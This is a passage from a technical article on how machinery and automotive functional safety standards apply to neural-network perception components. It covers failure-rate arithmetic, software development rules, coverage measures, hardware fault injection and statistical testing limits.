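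A subsystem can score 80 points even if its channels are identical. Two identical cameras with identical networks could therefore pass, although low sun that hides a person from one may well hide the same person from the other.

### A sensor, a controller and two contactors

Suppose the slow version of the factory machine needs PLr d. The safety function begins at the camera and ends at two contactors (heavy-duty relays) connected in series, so either can cut power to the drive motor. The calculation excludes the motor because the machine comes to rest without power. If the machine had to stop on a slope, the builder would also have to include a brake.

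Manufacturers supply the figures for the bought-in subsystems. The camera unit has PL d and a PFH of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the safety controller has PL e and a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The builder has to calculate the MTTFD of the contactors. Each has a B10D of 1.3 million operations. The machine stops once a minute, 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, which makes 240,000 operations a year. The MTTFD is therefore 1,300,000 / (0.1 × 240,000), or 54 years. This is an average, and one contactor in ten will have failed dangerously after 5.4 years, so the builder should specify replacement by then.

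A mean time to dangerous failure of 54 years corresponds to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for one contactor. The simplified method assumes that 2 per cent of these failures disable both contactors, which gives 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The controller uses extra contacts to check whether each contactor has opened, and this detects 99 per cent of dangerous failures. Cases where one contactor fails undetected and the other then fails add less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. The pair is in category 4 and has a PFH of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so it reaches PL e.

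| Subsystem | PL | PFH | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera unit | d | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 81% |
| Safety controller | e | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5% |
| Two contactors | e | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 14% |
| Whole function | d | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

The function reaches PL d, as required. In a fleet of 1,000 such machines, about three would lose the function each year.

The camera unit limits the safety function to PL d, because the total PFH would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ even if the controller and contactors never failed. For the faster machine, which needs PLr e, the builder would have to find a camera unit with PL e and a PFH below 3 × 10⁻⁸.

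The sum can also give the whole function a lower PL than its weakest subsystem. Three PL d subsystems with a PFH of 4 × 10⁻⁷ each add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL c. If builders don't know the PFH values, they can count subsystems instead. Up to three subsystems at PL d keep the function at PL d, and four or more reduce it to PL c. This rule assumes that each subsystem's PFH is in the middle of the PL d range, about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, so three add up to just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ and four exceed it.

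Builders therefore have a reason to define each function narrowly. Hauke and colleagues describe a large machine with 20 emergency-stop buttons and 50 drives. Counting all 50 drives might make the PFH too high, but nobody can stand near all of them at once. The builder instead counts one button, the controller and the three drives that endanger a person in the worst position.

*Understanding the new ISO 13849-1 for machinery testing*, a leaflet from the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, warns against describing a complete safety system by its category. This example shows why, since the contactors are in category 4 but the function as a whole reaches only PL d.

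### What the sum leaves out

As in IEC 61508, software adds nothing to the PFH but must follow development rules that become stricter with the level. This is why the PL of the whole function cannot be higher than the lowest PL among its subsystems, whatever the sum is. If a controller has excellent hardware with a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁸, but its maker developed the software only to the rules for PL c, the function gets PL c. The sum also omits other systematic failures, and Hauke and colleagues point out that good failure figures are of little help if someone uses the product in the wrong environment.

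The sum also leaves out whether the camera recognises people. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2022), the final draft of the current edition, defines a failure as the termination of a device's ability to perform a required function. If the network misses a worker crouching beside a pallet but stops the machine for the next person, the device has not lost that ability, so the miss does not count as a failure.

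This omission can be much larger than everything in the sum. The machine in the example has to stop for people 240,000 times a year. If the network overlooked only one person in a million, each machine would miss somebody about every four years. The calculated hardware failures amount to one in roughly 300 years, so misses would be about 74 times as frequent. To match the hardware, the network could miss only one person in 74 million. A single miss can kill, but a hardware failure is more serious because a machine with both contactors stuck will not stop for anyone until it is repaired, while a network that has missed one person will probably detect the next.

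According to TÜV Rheinland, manufacturers can use AI in the safety-related parts of a machine, but ISO 13849-1 contains no additional requirements for it.

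## What each level demands of software, and where a trained network falls short

ISO 13849 and ISO 26262 call for more rigorous software development at higher levels, because neither standard sets a failure rate for software. As the level rises, developers document more, test in more ways and bring in more independent people to check the result.

ISO 26262 requires evidence for individual software components, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. A carmaker therefore cannot rely only on testing the finished car. Part 6 of the standard contains tables of methods, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018) count 83 methods in the 2011 edition in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Each method is highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. Teams may use a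 different method if they explain why it is good enough.

The examples below assume a car without a driver, in which braking for pedestrians carries ASIL D.

### Requirements that engineers can trace

ISO 26262 requires a written safety requirement for every software function whose failure could make the car unsafe, with enough detail for a programmer to implement it. Teams must link each safety goal to its code and tests, in both directions, to show that no requirement has been forgotten and that the code does nothing unrequested. According to MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, teams must also derive the tests of each software unit from its requirements. Requirements can be written in plain language at ASIL A, but ISO 26262 highly recommends semi-formal notation, such as state diagrams, at ASIL C and D.

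Tracing each requirement to code and testing it works well for the program that controls the brakes. If a requirement limits braking to 4 m/s² on ice, an engineer can point to the lines of code that enforce that limit and write a test for them.

The network might be required to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki try to describe one. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out someone in a wheelchair. Nearly every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but so are most bins and bushes. A program would also need definitions of a leg and an arm, which are just as hard to write.

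The training images cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible input and the images are only a sample, perhaps an unrepresentative one. Training does not count as a check either, because its purpose is to fit the network to those images. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that human categories such as "pedestrian" seem to need examples as well as rules. If so, machine learning is used here because the specification is missing, and more careful writing will not supply it.

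Salay and Czarnecki therefore suggest specifying as much as possible. One useful kind of partial specification is an invariant, a change to the input that should not affect the output. If F is the network, I an image and g a change such as adding snow, the requirement is

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

Testers can check this on any number of unannotated images. Passing doesn't show that the network is right, since a network that never detects anyone also passes.

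They also recommend that the team ask, before any training, whether an ordinary program could do the job. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" completely and implement it with radar or laser sensors and signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so this is enough for a car that only needs to avoid hitting things. A car that has to anticipate that a person at the kerb may step into the road must also be able to tell a person from a bin.

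A requirement can instead specify performance. A worked example in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, requires a network to locate stop signs on the car's path correctly in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres. Testers can check this figure. However, O’Brien (2025) notes in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a set of slides from the certification company exida, that engineers cannot trace a requirement to its implementation inside a network.

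### Rules for design and code

Part 6 requires coding guidelines. The 2011 edition, as reproduced by LDRA, a maker of testing tools, highly recommends low complexity, strong typing and a restricted programming language at every ASIL. It makes no recommendation about defensive programming (writing code that copes with inputs that should never occur) at ASIL A, but highly recommends it at C and D. Further rules include limiting the use of pointers, avoiding recursion and not using one variable name for two things.

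These rules can be applied to the program that runs a network but not to the weights, which contain no variable names, pointers or recursion. Because the rules are meant partly to prevent mistakes and partly to keep the code readable, Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers choose the most readable type of model that can do the job and justify any less readable choice. This helps with simple tasks, where a developer might use a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can print out and check. Recognising people in photographs takes a far more complex model, and more powerful models are usually harder to read.

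ISO 26262 also limits component size, because small parts are easier to understand. Salay and colleagues point out that it is hard even to judge how complex a network is, so assessors cannot easily apply this rule.

### Tests and code coverage

In the table below, ++ means highly recommended, + means recommended and o means no recommendation. The marks for the first five methods come from Rapita Systems, a maker of verification tools, and apply to software tests. The coverage marks come from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

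| Method | A | B | C | D | Use on a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Only as far as requirements exist |
| Interface tests | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Yes |
| Fault injection | + | + | + | ++ | Yes, for example by altering weights |
| Tests of memory and processor use | + | + | + | ++ | Yes |
| Comparison of design model and code | + | + | ++ | ++ | Not in its usual form |
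| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + | Shows almost nothing |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Shows almost nothing |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ | Shows almost nothing |

Developers have to know what counts as a unit before they can test one. In a program, a unit is usually a function or a small group of functions, but in a network it could be a layer, a group of layers or the whole network. ISO's December 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, has an annex on this question.

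Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires tests to show that a software unit meets its specification. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that every failed test is serious, at any ASIL, because a programmer can correct the software for any known input. Networks normally get some test images wrong. The standard accepts a low failure rate for hardware but makes no similar allowance for these errors.

A network can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If most of the photographs with pedestrians were taken on sunny streets, the network may partly be reacting to brightness, and it will still do well on test photographs from the same streets. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that analysts also check why the network passed.

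Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. According to O'Brien, its purpose is to find missing requirements and unintended functions. If the tests cover every requirement but some code has not run, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. Parasoft, another maker of testing tools, calls 100 per cent coverage the norm for safety-critical applications.

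There are three measures, and the strictest takes noticeably more work. Suppose the controller brakes if a person is ahead and the car is moving, or if a passenger presses the emergency button. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, so one test in which the car brakes is enough for the braking command. Branch coverage requires a second test in which the car does not brake. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself:

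| Test | Person ahead | Car moving | Button pressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | do not brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | do not brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether there is a person ahead, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the car is moving, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2 for branch coverage and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. With ten conditions, these figures are 11, 2 and 1,024.

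The core of a program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies numbers, adds them up and, in many networks, replaces negative sums with zero, millions of times for each image. Processing a single photograph therefore runs every statement. It also covers both branches, because some sums are negative and others positive, and MC/DC requires no further tests because the decision has only one condition. One test image can give 100 per cent statement, branch and MC/DC coverage, even if the network has random weights and cannot recognise anything.

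Researchers have proposed coverage measures for the network itself, such as the share of its neurons that at least one test image activates. Salay and Czarnecki think such measures can serve the same purpose as code coverage. This seems optimistic. A programmer writes a branch to separate two cases, so running both sides of the branch tests both cases. Activating every neuron once leaves nearly all combinations of neurons untested, since 1,000 neurons that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰¹ combinations.

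Teams that design software as a diagram and generate the program from it can check the code by comparing it with the design model. Salay and Czarnecki rule this method out for machine learning, but there is a close equivalent. Developers often compress a trained network to fit on the car's chip, and they can run the original and compressed versions on the same images to see whether the outputs differ.

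### Fault analysis and repairs

At every ASIL, engineers also have to work out how each part could fail and what would happen next, often with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of possible failures, their consequences and the countermeasures. At ASIL C and D, ISO 26262 highly recommends that they also work back from the hazard to its possible causes, for example with a fault tree.

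Engineers can easily put a network in such a table if they consider only its inputs and outputs. Salay and colleagues argue that it can fail in just one way, by giving a wrong output for some input, and that most other software fails in the same way. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) analyse a network that estimates how full a car's battery is. They treat the network as a sensor and use the sensor failures that ISO 26262 lists: readings that are out of range, offset, stuck at one value or oscillating. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the car may then overcharge the battery, which can release gas into the passenger compartment.

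Finding the cause of an error is harder in a trained network than in conventional code. Salay and colleagues list the training set, the learning algorithm and the layout of the network as places where faults specific to machine learning can arise. When a brake controller ignores a command, a programmer can usually follow the calculation to the faulty line. Developers whose network misses a woman with an umbrella may suspect that the training set has too few umbrellas, but they can only add some, retrain the network and see whether it improves.

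Retraining a network can change all its weights at once, so the team has to test everything again. The new network may detect a woman with an umbrella whom the old one missed, but miss a cyclist whom the old one detected. When a programmer changes one line of ordinary code, the team can work out which other parts the change affects and repeat only the tests for those. Salay and colleagues note that training may produce a different network even from the same images, which makes it difficult to reuse earlier safety assessments.

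### Confidence in tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires teams to assess each software tool they use by asking whether a fault in it could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely they would be to notice. The answers give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Tools at level 1 need no further work. For the others, a good record of earlier use can be enough at ASIL A. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends testing the tool systematically or using one that its maker developed to a safety standard.

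Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a guide from a company that qualifies tools, applies the same principles to training frameworks, annotation tools and simulators. Errors in a compiler are easier to catch than errors in these tools, because they often make the compiled program fail a test. A bug in a training framework may only make the network slightly worse, and developers expect a network to make some mistakes anyway.

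Testing the finished network is a good reason to worry less about faults in the training framework, because poor training will lower the network's score. This doesn't hold for tools that process the test images. If an annotation tool loses the marks for people in wheelchairs, those marks will be missing from both the training set and the test set. The network is then trained to treat these people as background, and its score stays high.

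Differences between the developers' computers and the car can also cause errors. For example, the training software might shrink images with one formula and the car's software with another. ISO 26262 requires the test environment to be as close as possible to the real one. Salay and Czarnecki expect networks to be even more sensitive to such differences than ordinary programs.

### Independent review and the safety case

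The ASIL also determines how independent the assessors must be. A functional safety assessment is a judgement of whether the whole system has achieved functional safety. ISO 26262 does not require one at ASIL A and only recommends one at B. At C, the assessors must come from a different team. At D, they must be independent of the department that develops the system, including its management, resources and authority to release the product.

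Reviewers of ordinary software read the code. Salay and Czarnecki remark that reviewers could check a pedestrian detector even without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like and would recognise bad logic. However, reviewers could do this for a trained network only if they were able to read its logic.

Explanation tools may help. Some highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, so a reviewer can see whether the network reacted to the person or to the pavement. Others produce a sentence like the reason a human might give. Salay and Czarnecki reject these sentences as safety evidence because they need not reflect what happened inside the network.

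Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for all inputs, and ISO 26262 recommends it at ASIL C and D. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, can check precisely stated properties of a neural network, but nobody can write "detect pedestrians" as a formula. Skoglund and colleagues write that neither inspection nor formal methods can determine whether an AI model meets its safety requirements, which is true of detecting pedestrians but too broad for simpler properties.

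The final document is the safety case, a written argument that links the hazards to the safety goals, the requirements and the test results. For the brake controller, assessors can follow this argument from the hazard to a few lines of reviewed code. For the network, they can follow it only as far as the requirements and data, and then must rely on test statistics.

### The work at ASIL A and at ASIL D

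A team at ASIL A writes nearly as many kinds of document as a team at ASIL D, and the difference is mainly in their content. In this table, "expected" means highly recommended and "optional" means recommended. The entries on architecture follow AbsInt, which makes code analysis tools, and the entries on integration tests follow Parasoft.

| Document | ASIL A | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Software safety requirements | Plain language is enough | Semi-formal notation expected |
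| Check of the software architecture | Control-flow and data-flow analysis optional | Both expected, formal verification optional |
| Coding guidelines | Simple, strongly typed code in a restricted language | Defensive programming also expected |
| Unit test report | Requirements tests, interface tests and statement coverage expected | Fault injection, resource tests, branch coverage and MC/DC also expected |
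| Integration test report | Fault injection optional | Fault injection expected |
| Safety analysis | From faults to consequences | Also from hazards back to causes |
| Tool assessment | Record of earlier use can be enough | Systematic testing or development to a safety standard expected |
| Safety case | Review by another person | Review by people outside the department |
| Functional safety assessment | Not required | Required |

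A team can produce all of these documents for the program that runs the network. For the weights, it can report requirements tests, interface tests and fault injection, but little about coding guidelines or code coverage.

### Software in machines

ISO 13849 has shorter rules and divides software into two kinds. A machine builder writes safety-related application software (SRASW) for a particular machine, usually by connecting ready-made function blocks on a safety controller. A manufacturer writes safety-related embedded software (SRESW) to run inside a component, such as the camera unit, usually in a general-purpose language like C. If a builder writes application software in such a language, the rules for embedded software apply.

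In the factory machine that stops for people, the application software may be only a few blocks that open the contactors when the camera unit signals that a person is present. The builder needs a specification, a modular design and tests, and from PL c upwards also stricter measures such as more thorough reviews and documentation, none of which is difficult for such a small program.

The network is part of the embedded software, so the maker of the camera unit has to deal with the problem. Up to PL b, ISO 13849 requires basic measures such as documented design, structured code and functional tests. PL c and PL d add configuration management, coding standards, code reviews and more extensive tests. These rules don't have the long tables of methods found in ISO 26262, but like that standard, they assume there is code to review.

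At PL e, embedded software normally has to meet IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, at SIL 3. The 2010 edition includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of design techniques, with no recommendation at SIL 1 and a rating of "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

This entry covers only AI that corrects faults in a running system, though people sometimes read it as a ban on all AI. It does not cover a network that looks for people in camera images. A developer may also use a technique that is not recommended after explaining the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. Even so, a cautious assessor could cite the entry as grounds to refuse, and the 2010 edition contains no method for developing a trained network that the developer could cite in response. The fast version of the factory machine, which needs PLr e, is therefore much harder to get approved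 than the slow version, which needs PLr d.

This may change with the next edition. O'Brien expects it to make requirements out of the 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, which contains none.

### Counting the methods that transfer

In 2017, Salay and colleagues assessed how well the software techniques in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 apply to machine learning. Of the 75 techniques they counted, 34 apply to individual units, and they classed each of these as usable as it stands, usable after adaptation, or not applicable. About 40 per cent of the 34 were not applicable. Many of the others work unchanged because they are black-box techniques, which test outputs without examining the software's internals. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still work apply at the lower ASILs, so the standard offers less help where the risk is greatest.

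Salay and Czarnecki refined the count in 2018 by giving a recommended method 1 point and a highly recommended one 2. For each ASIL, they calculated

share still usable = points of usable methods / points of all methods

and then averaged the result over the four levels. The five test methods at the top of the coverage table show how this works. At ASIL A they have 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, and without the comparison of model and code 6 remain, or 86 per cent. At ASIL D all five have 2 points, so 8 out of 10 remain, or 80 per cent.

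Salay and Czarnecki calculated the share separately for two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the lack of a readable implementation:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Test methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but not readable | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checks such as reviews and code analysis. A pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most 26 per cent of verification and 52 per cent of testing remains, not counting what partial specifications can recover. These losses look larger than those in the 2017 analysis, partly because that analysis put techniques that need adaptation, such as walking through the code with a colleague, in a separate group.

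Both counts are rough guides. They weight a rule about variable names the same as a code inspection if both have the same marks, although the inspection probably finds far more dangerous mistakes. Salay and colleagues thought many rules were too closely tied to languages like C. They recommended replacing each rule with its purpose, for example by requiring accepted ways to make an implementation clearer instead of banning the reuse of variable names.

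Seven years later, ISO/PAS 8800 included its own gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, as Annex C. The seven-page annex contains no binding requirements. The headings in ISO's final draft show that it tailors Part 4, on system development, and Part 6, on software, to machine learning. According to Hawkins, the main text of the specification still requires developers to meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". For machine learning, according to O'Brien, checking performance requirements relies on statistical tests.

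ISO says AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so it did not replace the old tables with equally detailed ones for AI. Each project has to make its own argument that its system is safe, whereas a team working under Part 6 at least knows which methods an assessor will ask about. O'Brien sees this openness as good for innovation, but notes that the industry has not yet agreed on how to show that the risk is acceptably low.

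### The software around the network

Most of the software in a system with a trained network is ordinary code. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function, all elements without AI and conventional components inside the AI system. In Hawkins's road sign detector, for example, a conventional program adjusts the brightness of each image, removes noise and can reject images that are too dark or come from a damaged camera. Its developers can specify its requirements completely, review the code and measure coverage.

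The safety rules can apply to only some of a network's functions. Salay and Czarnecki describe a detector that draws a box around each object and names it. If only the box matters for safety, the naming function doesn't need the same rigour.

ISO accepts that ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technology. A small decision tree is a plausible example, because developers can review it like a program and apply branch coverage and MC/DC to it directly.

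Sharing a computer makes the separation harder. If the program that runs the network writes to the wrong place in memory, it can corrupt the brake controller's data. According to AbsInt, ISO 26262 requires developers to rule out such interference when software elements share memory. They can do this for a network with the usual code analysis, because the weights affect the numbers the program calculates but normally not where it stores them.

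The ordinary rules are worth applying to all this software, because a coding error in the brake controller can kill someone just as a missed pedestrian can. But the rules can only ensure that the car brakes correctly when the network detects a person. If the network misses the person, the car drives on even if the software has no coding errors. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools.

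The amount of ordinary software around a trained network depends on the design. Some developers have trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate programs for finding the lane or planning a path. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this approach. Any internal structure that emerges in such a network can change arbitrarily when it is retrained, so assessors have no stable parts to examine separately. In some cases, the network also needs exponentially more training data than a system with separate parts.

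## Why a learned component's failure rate is hard to compute

Assessors who cannot interpret a network can still measure how often it is wrong. However, they can rarely turn that measurement into a failure rate per hour and compare it with the limits for hardware, as they can for the chip that runs the network. This is because the higher integrity levels need more testing than anyone can do, and because camera images are weaker evidence than they seem.

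### Faults in the chip

A network's weights are stored in memory as bits, and cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit. Engineers can estimate the rate of these random hardware failures, but they also need to know what share of flips change the network's output. Researchers measure that share by fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose and comparing the outputs.

Qutub, Geissler and colleagues flipped single bits in three object detectors in *Hardware faults that matter* (2022). A flip in a weight silently changed the number of missed or invented objects in 1.5 to 4.2 per cent of images, and a flip in an intermediate result did so in 0.4 to 1.8 per cent. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) reports typical rates of 1 to 3 per cent for five networks.

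Most bit flips are harmless because of how computers store numbers. Flipping one of the last bits of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a millionth, but flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into about 10³⁸. A change that large can cause severe errors. In tests by Qutub's team, one detector reported an average of 333 nonexistent objects in each corrupted image, and another missed a third of the objects it had found before.

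Engineers can use these figures in the hardware calculation. Suppose a weight in memory flips once in a million hours and 3 per cent of flips corrupt the output. The dangerous failure rate is then 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Error-correcting memory that catches 99 per cent of the flips reduces it to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far below the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸.

*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) uses the same limit to calculate how often a single run of the network may fail. The accelerator gets a share of the chip's failure budget in proportion to its area. If it runs the network once every 0.3 milliseconds, at most one to two runs in 10¹⁶ may fail. Checking this doesn't require 10¹⁶ runs, because the failure rate is the known rate of bit flips multiplied by the fraction of flips that cause a failure, which fault injection can measure.

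The usual tests flip one bit at a time, but *TreeFI* (2026) notes that real faults may hit several at once. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, therefore flipped pairs of bits, which standard error correction cannot repair, in the network of a production driver-assistance system. With random pairs, the simulated car never crashed, but it came too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5 per cent of runs, compared with none of the runs without faults. However, these random flips changed only the signs of weights, not the exponents, where Qutub's team found the worst damage. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) separates faults that only shift a number from those that change the classification, so designers can see which parts of an accelerator to protect first.

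### The 3/n bound

Testers have to measure how often the network itself makes mistakes by running it and counting them, because there is no known rate, like the bit-flip rate for hardware, from which to calculate it.

Suppose the network misses each person with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance of n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95 per cent upper limit on p, testers look for the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

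(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. If a network detects 3,000 people in a row, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most one in a thousand. This means that a worse network would have missed somebody during the test at least 95 times out of 100, not that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. One miss in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

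The same formula works for hours if the failure rate is constant. The table applies it to the hourly limits for hardware, although neither ISO 13849 nor ISO 26262 sets such a limit for misses. The last column assumes 100 test machines that each run 4,000 hours a year.

| Level | Failures per hour below | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 4 weeks |
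| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 9 months |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 2.5 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7.5 years |
| PL e, ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 75 years |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 750 years |

A network that only just meets the limit has a 5 per cent chance of completing such a test without a failure. Even a network with a failure rate one tenth of the limit fails the test about one time in four. The test must also take place during normal use with people around, because the network can only miss a person when one is present.

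This problem predates neural networks in cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing cannot establish the failure rates expected of life-critical software. They also showed that running several independently written versions of a program does not solve the problem, because testing cannot show that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with earlier products, adds too little to fill the gap. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, if engineers know nothing else about it.

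Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its makers would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

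### The operational profile

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the network will meet in use. Software engineers call the mix of situations in use the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, argue that any reliability estimate should model it explicitly, because the same software is more or less reliable depending on how people use it. The failure probability is a weighted sum:

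p = sum of (share of the situation in use × miss rate in that situation)

Suppose a network misses one person in 100,000 in good light and one in 1,000 in dim light. If 5 per cent of the encounters in a test are in dim light, the network misses about one person in 17,000. If the machine is then used in a warehouse where 30 per cent of encounters are in dim light, the same network misses about one in 3,300, roughly five times as many.

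Test sets for neural networks are often deliberately unrepresentative of real use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that developers usually collect balanced data so that the network does well in every category, especially when they don't yet know where customers will use it. If developers know how often each category occurs in real use, they can correct for this by reweighting the results, and they can estimate those frequencies from unannotated recordings. This works for known categories such as light and dark, but developers can't reweight for a situation that nobody thought to list.

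### From misses per image to failures per hour

Developers normally report a miss rate per image, but a machine takes many images of each person. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a method that connects the miss rate per image to the rate at which the whole system misses an object. In its example, an aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign. A network examines 12 successive images, and the system warns the pilots if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of them. The safety analysis allows 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, a fairly loose target because the pilots also look out for the sign.

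If the network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the other images, the chance of at least 7 misses in 12 is

sum over m from 7 to 12 of C(12, m) × 0.1^m × 0.9^(12−m) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

Here C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The result is better than the target by a factor of four, even though the network misses one image in ten. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image.

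But successive images of a sign are nearly identical. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and concludes that the formula may be used to set the requirement but not to verify that a system meets it. For example, a network that misses one sign in ten completely and detects all the others in every image also has a miss rate of 0.1 per image, but it misses 500 times as many signs as the target allows.

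The effect is even larger for the factory machine that meets a person once a minute. Suppose its camera unit uses the same rule, 6 detections in 12 images, with a better network that misses 1 per cent of images. The machine's dangerous failures per hour are then 60 times the chance of missing a person in one encounter. The table keeps the overall miss rate at 1 per cent and changes only how the misses cluster.

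| Assumption about the misses | Chance of missing a person | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One person in a million is invisible in all 12 images, other misses independent | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One person in a thousand is invisible in all 12 images, other misses independent | 10⁻³ | 0.06 |
| Each person is either detected in all 12 images or in none | 0.01 | 0.6 |

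The network's hourly failure rate is one twentieth of the ASIL D hardware limit under the first assumption, but under the last, the machine fails to stop for somebody once every hundred minutes. An ordinary test on single images gives a failure rate of 1 per cent in all four cases. The hourly rate depends almost entirely on the proportion of people the network cannot detect at all, perhaps because they are crouching or wearing the same grey as the floor. To stay within the PL d limit, that proportion must be no more than one in 60 million.

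Correlation also reduces the value of test data. Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent images to measure a miss rate to within 0.012, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger error. A camera recording 30 frames per second takes that many images in about 15 minutes, but if they all show the same three people, they are not independent, and the testers learn only how often the component misses those three people.

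### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers usually know something about a component before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They express their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results. But after a test with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution for a rate they have never measured.

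Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only a limited belief, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the rate is below our engineering target". The method then finds the prior that gives the worst conclusion among all those consistent with that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars.

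If there are no failures, the worst case is simple. The assessors have confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, so the worst prior puts the rate exactly at ε with probability θ and otherwise just above p, the limit they want to claim. Each failure-free mile makes the second possibility slightly less likely. The number of miles needed for 95 per cent confidence is

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

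where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. To claim that the car is as safe as human drivers, with an engineering target a hundred times stricter, assessors need 69 million failure-free miles if θ is 0.9. If θ is 0.1, they need 476 million, more than the 275 million from the RAND study. For PL d, with a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour and θ at 0.9, the formula gives about 750,000 hours instead of 3 million.

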